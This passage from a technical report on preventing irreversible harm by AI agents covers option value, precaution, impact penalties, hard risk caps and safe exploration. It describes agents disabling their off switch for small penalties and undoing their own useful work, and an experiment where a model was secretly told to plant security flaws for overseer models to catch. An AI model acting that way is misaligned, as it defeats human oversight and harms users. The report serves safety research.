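Waiting to delete the old data can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose the disk is nearly full, and a day's delay might stop a database from recording new orders, a loss of another 100 points. With a 5% chance that somebody needs the old data, waiting was better by only 1.5 points, so a 1.5% chance of losing the orders would cancel that advantage. An agent that labels deletion "irreversible" and waiting "safe" will overlook this risk, so it has to check what each route could destroy.

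### Wrong probabilities and wrong values

The agent rarely knows $p$, the chance that somebody needs the data, but uncertainty alone changes little in this example. If $p$ is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the results depend only on the average, 5%, and the agent should wait.

A biased estimate does more damage, especially when it is too low. An agent that waits when it should have deleted loses at most 3 points. But if it believes the chance is 1% when it is really 20%, it deletes the data and ends up 15 points worse off on average than if it had waited. A designer who distrusts the agent's estimates therefore has a reason to make it check more often than its own calculations would justify, at least where checking takes little time or effort and destroys nothing.

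The agent may also misjudge how bad the loss would be. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) derives a motive for conservation from uncertainty about what people will want in the future, and an agent unsure what its user cares about can reason the same way. At a 5% chance, waiting is better than deleting whenever the average loss is above 70 points, so the agent does not need to know the exact loss. It can also use the day to ask the user how much the data matter.

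None of this helps if the agent gives the loss no weight. With a loss of zero, deleting is worth 10 points whatever $p$ is, so there is nothing to learn and the quasi-option value is also zero. The robot that broke the vase gave it no weight, so it would not have paused to find out what the vase was worth. Option value protects only the things that the agent already gives weight to or suspects it might have to.

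### Two conceptions of irreversible harm

Sunstein, an American legal scholar, pointed out that people mean different things when they call environmental harm irreversible. Some are thinking of option value, and want to pay a premium now to keep choices open, as an investor might buy the right to mine land later if the cost of extraction falls. Sunstein considered this meaning the better fit for climate change, where much of the argument is about how bad the damage will be and when governments will know.

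Others mean that nothing can replace what is lost. When a species dies out, money may compensate people for some of the effects, but nobody values tigers the way they value money. Sunstein calls such goods incommensurable, meaning that people do not value them on a single scale. He insists that their value is still finite, since people will pay to protect an endangered species, but only up to a limit.

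The two conceptions call for different behaviour. If an agent might delete a table of results that somebody could recompute at a loss of 100 points, the loss can be measured and the earlier arithmetic applies. If the agent might delete the only recording of a dead parent's voice, it can still use the arithmetic to work out that waiting would lose little, but the figure of 100 for the recording would be made up. Learning that the family wants the recording doesn't remove the difficulty, because the difficulty isn't a lack of information. People who want to protect the scientific evidence on Mars differ in the same way from those who value the planet as an untouched place.

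Sunstein says in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) that outsiders may be unable to tell whether compensation is enough. This is a concern when an agent is allowed to compensate for its own mistakes. Even after confirming that a refund went through, the agent cannot confirm that the customer is no worse off.

Sunstein admits that his second conception is hard to put into practice. A regulator cannot use it to decide how much to spend, and somebody will end up putting at least an implicit price on the loss. The conception is useful because it stops people from treating that price as a full description of what they are giving up.

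### The debate over precaution

The best-known rule for such decisions is the precautionary principle, which has many versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective protection where damage may be serious or irreversible. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) regards weak versions like this one as sensible. Elsewhere, he describes stronger versions as requiring regulation even if it is not yet clear that the risk is serious.

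His objection is that a strong version of the principle can forbid every option. Restricting fossil fuels may lead a country to build nuclear power stations, which also carry irreversible risks, so the principle forbids both using the fuels and restricting them. Banning a logging road may let an infection spread through the forest if the road is needed to remove diseased trees. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually looked at only one of the risks.

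In its place, Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed two narrower principles. If a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should spend money now to keep the option of preventing it later. If the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, they should take special precautions, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected loss from catastrophes.

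The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* defends the precautionary principle as practical guidance when nobody can do the calculation, and points to BP's repeated failures to stop its oil leak in the Gulf of Mexico. The example is a fair warning against trusting estimates of rare disasters, but it does not answer Sunstein's objection, because advice to "err on the side of caution" helps only when one side is clearly the cautious one. This condition holds for many agents. Keeping a file for another day is nearly always more cautious than deleting it, though a full disk is an exception.

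Another reply concerns harm that builds up. Joseph Guth, legal director of the American environmental network SEHN, argues that societies should stop justifying environmental damage case by case and limit the total to what the Earth can sustain. SEHN presents his argument in *The Cumulative Impacts Problem*. If losses simply add up, weighing each case correctly also gives the right total. Guth's argument is strong when one loss makes the next one worse, as when an agent deletes an original and then its backup. COSPAR's limit for all missions together guards against a similar mistake.

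Sunstein, citing the legal scholar David Dana, offers another defence of precaution. People sometimes gain by giving up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. A regulator prone to short-sightedness or industry pressure might likewise do better with a fixed rule than with case-by-case judgement. Sunstein replies that a commitment can also tie the regulator to the wrong course. For an AI agent, the defence is stronger than he allows, because the agent's goal can bias its calculation. In the deletion example, an agent rewarded for freeing storage has an incentive to conclude that nobody needs the data.

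### Whether to weigh some losses at all

Treating the loss of the most precious things as infinitely bad leaves an agent with no way to compare its options. If a loss is infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any finite gain. Almost every action carries some such chance, and so does waiting, since a disk can fail overnight. Nearly every option therefore has an infinite expected loss. COSPAR avoids this problem by limiting the probability of contamination instead of treating contamination as infinitely bad.

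A rule against certain actions is easier to defend as a remedy for poor judgement. In the example, an agent required to check before every deletion loses at most 3 points each time compared with the best choice, and the rule prevents the much larger losses that follow from a bad estimate. Similarly, the US National Environmental Policy Act requires government agencies to study a project's effects in advance but doesn't forbid them to go ahead. In an opinion Sunstein cites, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained that the timing matters because officials who start building before they have the facts are unlikely to tear the project down once they learn them.

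Rules also determine who bears the risk. The deletion example totals the points as if they all belonged to one person, but the user may gain the 10 while a colleague loses the 100. Sunstein similarly worries that the burden of keeping options open may fall on those least able to bear it. A favourable total does not give the user the right to risk a colleague's work. A rule that the agent must ask the owner first leaves the choice with the person who could lose the work.

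An outright ban on irreversible actions makes most sense where a reversible route is easy, the agent's estimates are unreliable, or the loss would fall on somebody who has not agreed to the risk. Where there is no reversible route, a ban may only cause a different loss. If the disk is about to fill up and nobody can reach the owner of the old data, forbidding the deletion means losing the new orders, so somebody still has to judge which loss is worse.

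## Penalizing irreversible side effects in the agent's objective

Option value cannot protect a vase to which the agent gives no weight. An impact penalty is meant to supply that weight without anybody having to list the vase, the sockets and the walls. The agent earns its usual reward minus a charge for how much it has changed the world. As Krakovna and colleagues write it, the agent receives at each step

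$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task and $s_{t+1}$ is the state the action leads to. The *baseline* $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the designer compares it with, the *deviation measure* $d$ gives the size of the difference, and the weight $\beta$ converts that difference into points.

The simplest measure applies the full penalty as soon as the agent can no longer return to the baseline, so the penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect", since after one irreversible step the agent has no reason to avoid another.

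### Relative reachability, worked by hand

Krakovna and colleagues' solution is to consider how easily the agent can reach every state, not just the baseline. They define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach 0. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over the set $S$ of all states:

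$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\left(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\right)$$

The maximum keeps states that have become easier to reach from cancelling out the losses.

Suppose the robot's world has only four states, because the box is either at the start or delivered and the vase is either whole or broken. The robot can carry the box in either direction, around the vase or through it, and each trip counts as one step. Nobody can mend the vase. The baseline is the state in which the robot has done nothing. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

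| State to reach | After doing nothing | After the detour | After the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box at start, vase whole | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Box delivered, vase whole | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Box at start, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Box delivered, vase broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |

Compared with doing nothing, the detour loses 0.1 in the first row and 0.09 in the last, so its penalty is 0.19/4 = 0.0475. The shortcut loses 1 in the first row and 0.9 in the second, so its penalty is 1.9/4 = 0.475, ten times as much. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and the penalty is 0 for the detour and 2/4 = 0.5 for the shortcut.

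In the example at the start of this report, the shortcut earned 4 points, the detour 2 and standing still 0. If the robot receives the penalty once, on delivery, it prefers the detour to the shortcut when 2 − 0.0475$\beta$ is greater than 4 − 0.475$\beta$, which requires a weight above about 4.7. It prefers the detour to standing still when the weight is below about 42. Any weight in between makes the robot choose the detour, but a designer who has forgotten the vase cannot calculate these limits.

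The penalty grows with each vase the agent breaks, but later vases add less than one might want. Suppose there are ten vases and $\gamma_r$ is 1. Breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second removes half of the remaining states and adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. The agent's incentive to spare the last vase is therefore 512 times smaller than its incentive to spare the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, perhaps using human feedback, because people value some far more than others.

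### Attainable utility preservation

A designer can also measure impact by what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed giving the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The agent does not pursue these goals, but it learns how well it could. Write $Q_i(s,a)$ for the total reward that the agent could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting for less. Write $\varnothing$ for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

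$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task and $\lambda$ is the weight. This is *attainable utility preservation*.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are arranging flowers in the vase, sweeping the floor and stacking boxes, and each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing. The shortcut lowers the value of arranging flowers to 0 and, because of the shards, the value of sweeping to 8. It raises the value of stacking to 11 because the robot ends up nearer the shelf. The changes add up to 10 + 2 + 1 = 13, and dividing by 30 gives a penalty of about 0.43 before weighting.

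Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random. The method would be of little use if designers had to guess the right ones, since they could then list what to protect. The researchers reasoned that breaking things interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have specified. Five random goals were enough in the world with the box that must not end up in a corner.

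The penalty also counts increases in the agent's ability to achieve goals. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so if the penalty counted only decreases, the agent could disable the switch without being penalized.

### What to compare the world with

A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline, an obvious choice, also counts changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalized for irreversible changes from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this behavior *interference*.

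With the *inaction* baseline, the designer compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent's task is to save it. Once the agent has taken the vase off and collected its reward, the world differs from the baseline, in which the vase breaks, so the agent may put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. Undoing its own useful work in this way is called *offsetting*.

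Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and it gains nothing by putting the vase back. But the penalty can miss harm that happens later. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase.

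The same gap can let an agent disable its off switch for only a small penalty. In Turner and colleagues' example, an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays switched on, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so acting now changes the attainable reward by only one point. With the discount they used in their experiments, the penalty should have been 250 points. They address this by simulating several steps of inaction after both acting and doing nothing, then comparing where the two simulations end. This requires a model that predicts how the world will change.

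"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so a self-driving car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. A software agent can usually do nothing by not calling a tool, but stopping halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

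The measures so far rest on intuition about what counts as impact. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derived one from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for being able to complete an unknown future task:

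$$\beta\, D\,\sum_i p_i\,V_i(s),\qquad V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that task $i$ comes next, $V_i(s)$ is the value of being able to complete it from state $s$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1 - \gamma$ before that.

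On its own, this reward leads to interference, because some future tasks involve the sushi. In a second version, the agent gets credit only for tasks that it could also have completed after doing nothing. The designer imagines a reference agent that did nothing until now and then sets off for the same goal. The task is complete only when both have arrived, so the slower one determines the value:

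$$V_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

If nothing happens by chance, this equals the smaller of the two reachabilities. In the four-state world, the average is 0.9025 for doing nothing, 0.855 after the detour and 0.4275 after the shortcut. The detour therefore loses 0.0475 and the shortcut 0.475, the same as their relative reachability penalties. Krakovna and colleagues showed that in any world without chance, the two methods give the same incentives and the agent has no incentive to interfere. They left worlds with chance for later work.

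They also argued for returning to the inaction baseline, using the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and simulations, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. In the inaction baseline, the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

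The agent should close the door but should not put the rescued vase back on the belt, although both actions bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent. Somebody wanted the vase saved, and neither baseline contains that information. Discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the rescued vase test in the earlier experiments, and the 2020 experiments did not include that test.

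### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested their design in five small grid worlds. The agent received 1 point for completing its task. The researchers also kept a score that the agent never saw, and they subtracted 2 points from it if the agent caused the side effect. They drew 30 random auxiliary goals for each trial and trained the agent for 6,000 episodes. In the table, "AUP" means attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline, unless another baseline is named.

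| Agent | Box in corner | Person in the way | Off switch | Rescued vase | Moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
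| AUP without simulations | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with simulations | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The table mostly compares baselines and other design choices. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The agent in the last row also had a perfect model of its world, which real agents lack.

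When Krakovna and colleagues revised their 2018 paper, they tried every combination of three baselines and three measures. Relative reachability and attainable utility, each with the stepwise baseline, avoided interfering with the sushi, offsetting with the vase and pushing the box into the corner. But for each combination, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one with the best hidden score. The results therefore show that a good weight existed, but not that a designer could have found it without knowing the right behaviour.

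The 2020 experiments used a fairer rule for weighting the extra reward, choosing the highest weight at which the agent still completed its task. In one world, the agent had to collect two coins and could reach them faster by pushing two boxes against walls, where they became stuck. Collecting a coin was also irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state lost that reward whether or not it trapped the boxes. It trapped both, as did an agent with no extra reward. The future-task agent trapped neither. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A future-task agent that used a neural network to approximate it trapped about one box per episode, compared with three for the agent without the extra reward.

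### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns nearby do not affect its score. Disturbing one cell can set off changes far away. To measure the damage, Wainwright and Eckersley ran each level with and without the agent and compared where the green cells were, averaged over 1,000 time steps.

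They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Even at the best weight the agents did a lot of damage, and at higher weights they tended to do nothing. In levels where generators produced new cells at random, the agents destroyed the new patterns to bring the grid closer to its starting state, which is a larger-scale version of the sushi problem.

A SafeLife level has billions of possible states, so nobody can compute reachability between all pairs. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the game into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make this number large. They trained an agent to pursue this goal for a million steps, then trained a new agent on the real task with the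 penalty, slowly raising the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the new agent with one trained using the same algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near random generators | 111% | 39% |

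Agents with the simple starting-state penalty caused less damage than those with attainable utility on two of the three tasks without generators, but they earned less reward, and near the generators they usually earned none.

Surprisingly, preserving the ability to raise one arbitrary number protects green patterns. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes almost any goal harder to achieve, but they could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. They also tested the agents on the levels used for training, so the results in the table are weak evidence of how the agents would perform on unfamiliar levels. Because the agent learns from the penalty, it can still do serious damage during training, which is harmless only in a simulation.

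### Undoing mistakes and planning around them

Later researchers used parts of the idea for other purposes. Sorstkins and colleagues combined their *rollback*, which returns the agent to its previous state after a bad move, with a penalty based on their running average of returns, $\Phi(s,a)$:

$$r'=r-\lambda\left(1-\Phi(s,a)\right)$$

The rollback and the penalty were tested separately over 100,000 episodes. In the grid world with the cliff, an ordinary agent fell 2.2 times per episode. With only the rollback, it fell 0.004 times, while with only the penalty it fell slightly more often than the ordinary agent. The pattern was the same in a game where a taxi must not pick up or drop off passengers in the wrong place. The ordinary taxi made about 110 illegal attempts per episode, and the taxi with both the rollback and the penalty needed about 112 rollbacks. This suggests that it kept making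 bad moves, which the simulator then erased. The published averages also suggest that the agent lost no points for an erased move, so it had little reason to learn.

Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) found a related error in planning in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*. Their planner uses a *latent world model*, a network that compresses images into lists of numbers and predicts how actions will change them. Such planners usually prefer the plan whose predicted result is closest to the goal. In one of their examples, the direct route takes 10 steps across ice, but half the time the agent falls through and stays stuck for the rest of a 50-step episode. The direct route therefore takes an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps, so a safe 20-step detour is better.

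A planner with a symmetric distance, which is the same in both directions, cannot represent this. Let $z$ be the state just before the fall, $z'$ the state after it and $g$ the goal. Falling takes one step, so a symmetric distance also puts the way back at one step or less. Since going through $z$ cannot be shorter than going directly,

$$d(z',g)\le d(z',z)+d(z,g)\le 1+d(z,g)$$

The fall therefore adds at most one step to the distance, even though the agent will never arrive. Chowdhury and colleagues trained an asymmetric distance on recorded episodes. No episode led from the water back to the ice, so training increased the distance in that direction. On four tasks, with everything else equal, the planner succeeded 88.9% of the time with the asymmetric distance and 61.1% with a symmetric one.

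The gain did not extend to every task. When a robot had to push a block around a pit, the full method succeeded 13.5% of the time, while the existing planner, which pushed the block straight across, succeeded 37.5% of the time. The method can also misclassify a reversible action as irreversible if nobody has tried the way back. And it protects only the agent's own goal, so it doesn't penalize breaking a vase if that doesn't delay the agent.

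The result is still a reason for caution about using a distance between states as an impact measure. Krakovna had already objected in 2018 that a symmetric distance penalises saving a vase as much as breaking one. Attainable utility has the same fault because it counts gains and losses alike, but the one-step limit does not apply to it. If a single step makes an auxiliary goal impossible, the agent is penalised for the whole loss.

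### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. Instead of learning values for auxiliary goals, they ask several overseers, which can be smaller language models, to score each proposed action $a$ and a cautious default $a_0$. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

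$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where $U$ is the agent's own rating and $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$. The designer does not have to choose the weight. After each action, someone observes the loss $\ell_t$, between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst, and the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will accept and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss stays below $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks as the agent takes more actions. They assumed that the default is harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish the default from every other action.

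In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each fix using ten reviews, each covering only the fix and four random files. Always choosing the most thorough fix solved 29.0% of the problems but let through a flaw in 55.0% of cases. With a target of 5%, flaws got through in 5.0% of cases, but only 14.3% of the problems were solved. Always choosing the least thorough fix, which never contained a planted flaw, solved 12.0%.

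The trade-off was better in a text adventure played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a target of 15%, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty, and the agent earned about as many points. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the agent earned about a quarter fewer points.

The method is poorly suited to irreversible harm because the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. With the settings for the software test and a 5% target, a flaw raises the weight by 0.285 and each clean fix lowers it by 0.015. After 19 clean fixes, the weight returns to its earlier value and the agent can take the same risk again. This may be acceptable if someone can later remove the flaw, but not if the agent deletes the only copy of a file. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Neither experiment measured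 whether the agent's actions could be undone.

### Objections and replies

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose even when the measure of side effects is good. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, finishing the task ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − $\lambda$, and the agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving when the weight was too high.

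Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This works in the four-state world, because the robot starts to take the detour when the weight falls just below 42. But if something blocks the detour, the robot stands still until the weight falls below about 8.4, and then it goes through the vase. A designer who lowers the weight therefore has to check both whether the agent reaches its goal and how.

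The penalty is hard to compute in rich environments because it requires estimating what the agent could still do from each state. A single auxiliary goal made this feasible in SafeLife, and overseers make it feasible for language-model agents. But the penalty covers only what the auxiliary goal or the overseers detect. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the default, the penalty is zero, and increasing its weight won't stop the agent.

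An agent can also satisfy the measure but defeat its purpose, as when it returns the rescued vase to the belt. Changing the baseline helps with known cases, but there may be others. All these measures are based on the agent's own abilities. If an agent moves a colleague's files to a folder that only it can open, the colleague loses access, but relative reachability without discounting gives a penalty of zero because the agent can still put everything back. Krakovna also notes that people may care about effects that close off no options. An agent that reads someone's diary and puts it back would be an example. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim a complete solution, and they suggest combining a penalty with human oversight. The penalty would reduce how much people have to teach the agent, and people could catch what the measure misses.

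Finally, a penalty on change discourages useful change. Krakovna and colleagues concede that this is worse when the penalty counts gains as well as losses, but counting only losses lets the agent disable the off switch without penalty. If the designers want a large change, they can make it the task and reward it enough to outweigh the penalty. That does not help with benefits that nobody thought to request. An agent that notices a failing backup while doing something else has no incentive to repair it, since doing nothing incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that this baseline may lead agents to do nothing just when safety requires them to act. A software agent could often easily report the failing backup to its owner instead, but its designers would have to reward it for doing so.

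## Setting hard limits and showing that they are met

A deduction of 5 points for the broken vase was enough to make the robot carry its box the long way. Suppose a manager now adds a bonus of 10 points for arriving within six steps. The shortcut now scores −1 + 10 = 9 points and the detour still scores 2, so the robot takes the shortcut and breaks the vase. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty in this way. A hard limit instead rules out every plan that exceeds it, however many points the plan would score.

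Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that engineers who train neural networks should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Lowering a penalty's weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest. Finding a suitable weight is also a problem, as it is with impact penalties. In one of their examples, which required a network to work without half of its connections, finding the weight took seven full training runs.

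A hard limit on risk can lead an agent to choose an option that no penalty weight would. Suppose an agent can free storage in three ways. Archiving everything earns 2 points and carries no risk of losing data. Deleting only apparent duplicates earns 4 points at a risk of 1 in 10,000, and deleting everything old earns 10 points at a risk of 2 in 10,000. If the agent loses $w$ points for each 1 in 10,000 of risk, the scores are 2, 4 − $w$ and 10 − 2$w$. The agent deletes everything old if the weight is below 4 and archives everything if it is above 4, but no weight makes it delete only the duplicates. With a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, it chooses that option. An agent that tossed a coin between the other two options would earn an average of 6 points at the same average risk, but half of its runs would carry twice the permitted risk.

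Agents penalized for failures may also keep causing a few of them. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent learned the video game Pong while an overseer blocked every catastrophic move. After the overseer stopped blocking these moves and the agent only lost points for them, it still attempted about 1.2 per 100 episodes. The rate reached zero only when the researchers switched off both the agent's learning and the randomness in its choices.

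### Maximizing reward under a cap on risk

With a limit, the agent has to solve a constrained decision problem. It looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those that keep the probability of harm low enough:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{irreversible harm at any step})\le\Delta$$

*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) calls $\Delta$ the "risk budget". The budget covers the whole run, so an agent that takes a risk early has less of it left for later.

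A hard limit has to apply to the probability of harm. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) points out that many constrained methods limit only the average loss. Limiting the average loss to 100 points per run allows a guaranteed loss of 100, but it also allows a 1% chance of losing 10,000.

*Vulcan* (2018) argues that a constant cap is too rigid, because mission designers accept more risk for a much more valuable mission. It lets the permitted probability rise with the expected reward, but at a decreasing rate. This rule matches how people plan missions, and it is at least written down. But it has the same weakness as a penalty, since an agent that overestimates its reward may take more risk. For irreversible harm to other people's property, a constant cap is safer.

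### Exploring only where the way back stays open

An agent in an unfamiliar place has to learn what its actions do, and it may get stuck while learning. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) let an agent explore only where it can probably return. They objected that most learning methods of the time assumed an agent could eventually recover from any mistake, whereas a crashed robot helicopter cannot recover on its own.

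Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random time $T$. Its exploration is safe at level $\delta$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that would bring it back to its starting state $s_0$ with at least that probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Pr(\text{return to } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\right]\ge\delta$$

The average is taken over both the agent's possible positions and the possible terrains. The agent must use the same return policy whatever the terrain turns out to be. If the way back is either left or right and the agent cannot tell which, a way back exists, but the agent can't rely on finding it. Planning for the average terrain also fails, because an average can hide the differences between possible terrains.

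Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, although it rules out some safe policies.

The rule, which requires a minimum probability that the agent can return, was tested on a simulated rover in a real area of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, and without the rule it entered a crater and could not get out. With the required probability set at 0.98, it learned about 2.4 times as much about the terrain as it did without the rule, and at 0.70 about 11 times as much. Staying able to return therefore helped it to explore, although a level of 0.98 still permits a 2% chance of being stranded. The rule also protects only what the state describes. This rover's state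 was essentially its position, so the rule would not stop it from leaving microbes in a damp spot as long as it could drive back.

### Why the cap cannot be zero

At a safety level of 1, the simulated rover could not explore at all. Its estimates of the height of unseen ground were never exact, so every move carried a small chance of stranding it. Capping the chance of harm at zero has the same effect on any agent that acts under uncertainty, and even standing still meets that limit only if it is harmless.

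*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two doors that the agent cannot tell apart. One leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only find out where a door leads by going through it, and it cannot go back.

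Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do. The agent asks in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones. The researchers proved that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks, both shrink towards zero. The guarantee can take a very long time to have any effect. If describing the world takes $n$ numbers, the guaranteed average shortfall after $T$ steps falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. When $n$ is 10, halving it takes about four million times as many steps.

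An agent with nobody to ask can still decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that can abstain and receive a safe, known reward, and recommends abstaining in unfamiliar cases. But if every case is far from anything the agent knows, the agent has no safe way to learn and never becomes useful.

### From one run to ten thousand

As with space missions, a cap on each run does not limit the total. If each of $n$ independent runs fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

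$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a cap allows each run a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm can reach about 1% after 100 runs, 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. A company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day could comply with the cap on every task and still expect about one irreversible harm a day.

The company should therefore set a total allowance for the chance of any failure and divide it among the runs. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one run fails is never more than the sum of the individual chances, even if the failures are related. A total allowance of 1 in 1,000 for 10,000 runs leaves 1 in 10 million for each run. NASA divided its share of the contamination allowance among planned missions in the same way.

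The shares need not be equal. If 9,900 of the runs have no tools that can do irreversible harm, the other 100 can have 1 in 100,000 each, a hundred times an equal share. If the company doesn't know how many runs there will be, it can reserve half of the allowance for the first year, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds the allowance.

Thousands of copies of one model share its flaws, so their runs don't fail independently. The chance of at least one failure may therefore be far below 63%, but a single flaw may destroy thousands of files together. The company would need a separate limit on the size of the loss.

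### The lunar repair robot

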